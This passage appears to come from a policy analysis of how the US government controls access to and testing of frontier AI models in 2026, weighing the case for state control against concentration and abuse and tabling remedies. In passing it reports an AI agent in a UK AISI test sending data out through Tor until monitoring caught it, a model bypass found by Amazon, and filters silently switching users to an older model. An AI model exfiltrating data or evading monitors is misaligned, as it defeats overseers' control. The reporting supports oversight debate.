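European law is the clearest exception to this pattern. Its rules on access are public, and the EU's courts can review the Commission's fines. But the Commission has hardly used these powers, so the table compares written European rules with actual American conduct.

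The export order was the harshest American measure, but also one of the easiest to contest because, unusually, it was binding and cited a statute. This gave Legion something to challenge in court, whereas customers have almost nothing to challenge when a company quietly complies with a request.

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 would widen access. It tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", according to the text in the Federal Register. Few of these organisations would be on a developer's list of its fifty most important partners. The number that have received such a model is not public.

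### The case for government control

Intelligence agencies sometimes know which foreign groups are already inside American networks and which flaws they are using. A developer can measure how well its model hacks, but it may not have this information. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* gives this as a reason for state testing institutes, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

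Governments also have secure facilities for dangerous tests. Britain's accident in July showed that a state laboratory can fail, but also that good staffing helps. The UK AI Security Institute discovered the problem when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, whereas a small non-profit might have had nobody watching.

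Companies also lack a public mandate. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it made a decision about other people's safety that nobody had elected it to make. Just Security welcomed the decision but added that "relief is not the same as security". A less cautious company could have sold the same model.

The launch of Fable 5 gave a smaller example of private discretion. When the model's filters flagged possible distillation, they at first switched the user to an older model without telling them. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch, according to the Stimson Center.

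A government can also hold competitors to the same rule. If one company delays a dangerous model for two months so that defenders can prepare, but a competitor sells an equally capable one after two weeks, the delay achieves little. Companies that agreed among themselves to hold back products might break competition law, but officials can ask all of them to wait.

Even some opponents of restrictions see value in the extra time. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, calls the June shutdown reckless but accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time". Mozilla's Firefox team had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 271 bugs in a single release. But more time helps only if people use it to repair software, and Krikorian cites Anthropic's count of 1,596 flaws disclosed to open-source projects by late May, of which 97 (about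 6%) had patches.

These arguments justify different powers. A government's secret knowledge and secure buildings are good reasons for it to test a model, and the need for repairs is a good reason to delay one, but none of them helps officials decide which of two banks should get the model first. That choice needs a public mandate, and Congress has passed no law for choosing an AI developer's customers. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act, an older law that gives the president powers over industry, as a way to compel companies to hand over models, but officials are not known to have used it for this.

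### The case against a single gatekeeper

When one body decides who tests a model, who uses it and what the public is told, it may exclude the people most likely to notice its mistakes. If officials wrongly clear a dangerous model, another tester can warn the public before launch only if it has access to the model and permission to publish. If they wrongly restrict a harmless model, the developer will probably know, but it has good reason to negotiate privately because the same officials may review its next model.

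The Fable dispute was unusually open because Anthropic chose to argue in public and show Amazon's report to an outside expert. If Anthropic had kept quiet, outsiders would have had only the administration's description of the danger.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a licensing system for AI like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. It expects such a system to help established companies and punish those out of political favour. Yet it argued in July that the White House's informal process was in some ways worse, because an agency created by Congress has to make decisions on technical grounds, give public reasons and hear appeals. Cato's opposition to formal licensing makes this comparison more persuasive.

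The Associated Press story on ABC News compares AI testing with car safety. American officials crash cars into walls, measure what happens to the dummies inside and publish the data. This lets a carmaker that disputes a rating and a campaigner who thinks it too generous argue over the same figures. For an unreleased AI model, the developer and its critics usually have no government figures to argue over.

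The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's most important outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same standard should apply when officials say that a model is safe, or too dangerous to release.

Outsiders can check the government to some extent now. UK AISI published its own tests of Mythos Preview, and METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol the day its restricted preview began. Reporters uncovered most of the private requests, but they can find only what somebody is willing to leak. The claim that officials have "rejected or pulled back several" unreleased models remains unconfirmed.

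Some critics object to anyone holding this power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May that any "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations. It preferred that developers voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. But ten days after Executive Order 14409 set out a voluntary review, officials still used export controls against a developer.

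### Three kinds of concentration

Critics of these measures use "concentration" for several different problems. A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Executive Order 14409 concentrates power in one agency by letting the NSA's director set the threshold for review. He must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, but this check weakened in November, when Jay Clayton temporarily took over the cyber office on top of his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). As intelligence director, Clayton already oversees the group of agencies that includes the NSA, so he is hardly independent of it.

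In June the problem was closer to the opposite, as a developer could hardly tell whose approval it needed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, yet he received Amazon's concerns. The Commerce Secretary then signed the export order, and two White House offices handled GPT-5.6. Giving one agency clear responsibility might have helped, as long as a separate body could review its decisions.

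The request about British testers shows that control over access is concentrated in one country, because it shut out a well-resourced tester abroad. A commentator quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Dividing authority among several American agencies would not have restored UK AISI's access.

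If one country controls access, it could also use that control as leverage in unrelated disputes. In the same article, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". No official is known to have set such a condition, though published rules would not prevent officials from doing so.

The customer lists and the unpublished framework show a government sharing power with the companies it chose. The largest developers have seen the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan.

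The companies and the government can both benefit from this closeness. RUSI points out that for a company, the benefits of being named a trusted partner may outweigh the drawbacks, because the status helps it win government contracts. But each company negotiates alone, so officials can pressure them one at a time. RUSI adds that Trump and other officials have favoured the government taking stakes in AI companies, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. If the government owned part of one developer, it would have a financial interest in how it reviewed that developer's competitors.

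These roles can overlap closely, as in the Fable dispute, where Amazon found the bypass and was also Anthropic's investor, reseller and Glasswing partner. Reporting the bypass probably hurt Amazon's own investment, so its motive need not have been selfish. Still, few security researchers with the same finding could have discussed it with the Treasury Secretary.

### Testing the abuse argument

The strongest evidence of possible abuse is the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reported that some policy experts saw the directive as a response to the dispute. The export order followed a week later, and the Defense Secretary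 celebrated it.

Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. British tests offer some evidence that such models existed. Krikorian notes that GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. But the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were newer than Mythos Preview, so the comparison does not settle whether Anthropic's models deserved special treatment.

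Other evidence counts against retaliation. Two weeks after the export order, officials restricted a model from OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon. They treated OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of issuing a legal order. However, OpenAI complied, whereas Anthropic, according to David Sacks, had refused to withdraw or fix Fable 5. The difference in treatment could therefore reflect Anthropic's refusal rather than the earlier quarrel. It would help to compare a company on good terms with the Pentagon that refused a similar request, but no such case is public.

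Trump also softened his position quickly. RUSI reports that he said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat after a meeting at the G7 summit in June. Commerce lifted the order by the end of June.

The administration had a possible motive, and its action was harsher than the published evidence justified. That does not prove the motive caused the action. Internal documents might prove it, but the only known lawsuit over the order ended before a court could examine any.

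The removal of CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, is weaker evidence. He had worked at Anthropic, but he may have been removed for another reason. The Daily Signal also corrected its story, which had wrongly said he would leave the centre.

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner describes hypothetical scenarios in which officials give early access to a favoured party before an election or to a company linked to the president's family. He also imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. Trump's order against "woke AI" shows the administration's interest in model outputs, but there is no documented case of it using a safety review to pursue that interest.

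The November 2026 midterm elections passed without a known case of such favouritism towards a party. A short head start on an ordinary chatbot would probably have made little difference, since both parties could already buy very capable models. A restricted cyber model would matter more, because a party that could scan its own computers with Mythos 5.1 would be better protected against hackers than an opponent without it.

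Conner's examples still help in judging the rules. If officials had rejected a party's application for early access, the developer might have known, but the party might never have learned why. Exposing the decision would have depended on the developer, which needed the same officials' goodwill for its next release. This is a serious weakness in the rules, even if nobody has exploited it.

### Remedies and their costs

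| Remedy | Failure it would address | Case it might have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Developers cannot predict a review | Fable 5 | Developers may tune models to stay just below them |
| Release by default when time expires | Delay without a clear end | GPT-5.6 | A dangerous model may go out before testers finish |
| Written reasons and appeal | Mistaken or biased decisions | The June export order | Slower decisions and a greater risk of exposing secrets |
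| Statutory access for independent testers | Nobody outside can check a result | CAISI's unpublished tests | More chances of leaks and accidents |
| Parallel testing by allies | Dependence on one government's judgment | The request about British testers | More work for developers and possibly conflicting standards |
| Reports to Congress | Patterns hidden across many private decisions | The customer lists | Reports come late, and members may use them for party advantage |

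Published thresholds would let a developer plan for a review, but officials could still enforce them against one company and not another. The review also needs a sensible time limit. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or simply the period that could be negotiated. The limit was cut from 90 days after lobbying, which suggests that negotiation played a large part. Officials could answer the question by publishing how long their tests take.

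Under one proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Release by default would put pressure on CAISI to finish, but Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that an understaffed office could run out of time. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough capacity to meet it.

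For a rough estimate of the capacity that might take, suppose five developers each release a frontier model every 80 days, Anthropic's approximate pace with Fable in 2026. Together they would release about 23 models a year. If each review takes 30 days, about two will be under way at any time (23 × 30 ÷ 365 = 1.9), and more when companies launch together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September. If CAISI spent its entire regular budget of $10 million on these reviews, it would have roughly $435,000 per model. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

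More money would make default release safer, but the government would still need an emergency power in case testers find a serious danger on day 29. Rozenshtein recounts that Dario Amodei has argued for a power "to block or deter deployment" of models that third-party tests show to be unacceptably dangerous. Amodei also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Written reasons and an appeal are the most direct form of that protection. If officials must explain why they restricted one model, the next developer can ask for the same treatment. The explanation can leave out secret details. In an emergency, a restriction could take effect immediately and the appeal could follow, though a company that won its appeal weeks later would already have lost sales.

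An appeal open only to developers would not help a rejected customer, who may not know of the rejection. Officials should therefore notify rejected applicants too and give them a short reason. This would mean more paperwork, but should be manageable with a few hundred applicants.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. That would give elected politicians the final decision, but a vote could easily take longer than a 30-day review, and members might vote along party lines. A court or an independent appeal board seems better suited to individual decisions.

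Independent testers could check both the company and the government. Interest in requiring such tests is growing in the United States and Britain. In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also called for tests of whether models can escape the sealed environments used to study them. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law requiring it (eWeek, 2026, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

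A right of access would need a limit on who could use it, because every additional tester adds some risk. A legislator could begin by granting access to one or two qualified groups per model and letting them work on the developer's servers. The hard part is choosing those groups without letting the government or the developer exclude critics.

In its analysis of the CAISI proposal, the institute suggests another approach, which is for the government to run the assessments itself. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the institute argues, this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. Government assessments would probably be more independent of the companies, but they would not act as a check on the government itself, so they cannot replace every private tester.

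Allied testers can provide that check without relying on a company for future contracts. If two teams each have a one-in-five chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25. Teams that use similar methods will miss some of the same things, so the gain is smaller. CEPA warns that competing national standards could leave developers with confusing, overlapping tests. Countries could reduce the confusion and overlap by agreeing on common test conditions while keeping some tests of their own.

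Reports to Congress could reveal patterns that no single appeal would show, such as long reviews for one company and short ones for its competitor. De Mooy proposes that an agency that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures could cause its authority to expire unless Congress renewed it. The threat of losing authority would give officials a reason to report, but a lapse could leave the country without a review just when a dangerous model was due for release.

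For now, the reporting duties fall mainly on developers. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. No public rule requires the government to disclose how it reviews their models.

Officials could start to change this without a new law. Executive Order 14409 lets them share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". They could give a few outside researchers enough detail to repeat an unclassified test, and publish the number of reviews and their outcomes. But a later official could end these practices as easily as the White House paused CAISI's public reports in June.
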